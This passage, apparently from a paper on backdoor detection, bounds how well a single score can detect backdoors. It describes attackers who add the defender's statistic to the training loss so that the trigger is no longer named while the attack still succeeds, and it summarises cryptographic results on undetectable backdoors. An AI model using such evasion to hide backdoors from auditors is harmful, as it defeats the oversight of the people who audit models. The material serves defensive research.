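$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\max_A\,\big|Q(A)-P(A)\big|.$$

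A cut-off $t$ flags the set of values above $t$. Its detection rate is the probability of that set under $Q$, and its false-alarm rate is the probability under $P$, so for every $t$

$$\text{detection rate}-\text{false-alarm rate}\le\mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

If the distance is 0.02, a defender who accepts 1% false alarms can detect at most 3% of the backdoors. The same limit applies to more elaborate rules for the same score, such as flagging both very high and very low values, because they also select a set of values to flag.

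An attacker who knows the score can try to shrink this distance. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, attackers added the defender's statistic to the training loss as a penalty. At all four penalty strengths, the ASR stayed at 100% and clean accuracy did not change, but the method no longer named a trigger token for either tested trigger. The weights still contained evidence of the backdoor, since a trigger token ranked first in at least one layer of all eight models, even though another token had the highest score across layers. Detection from one score can therefore be much more limited than detection from the weights as a whole.

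*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* cites three cryptographic results on whether a backdoor can be hidden from every possible test of the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues show that, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, an attacker can plant backdoors in some two-layer networks without any efficient auditor being able to detect them. Choudhary and colleagues show that backdoors in pretrained convolutional networks and vision transformers can also be undetectable to efficient auditors. The result mentioned earlier, from Bogdanov and colleagues, holds even against auditors with unlimited computing power because the clean and backdoored weights are almost the same statistically.

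All three results assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly. Kaneko argues that the opposite holds when the attacker can only poison the training data, because an auditor with the weights can reconstruct any trigger that a model can learn to recognise through ordinary training on poisoned examples.
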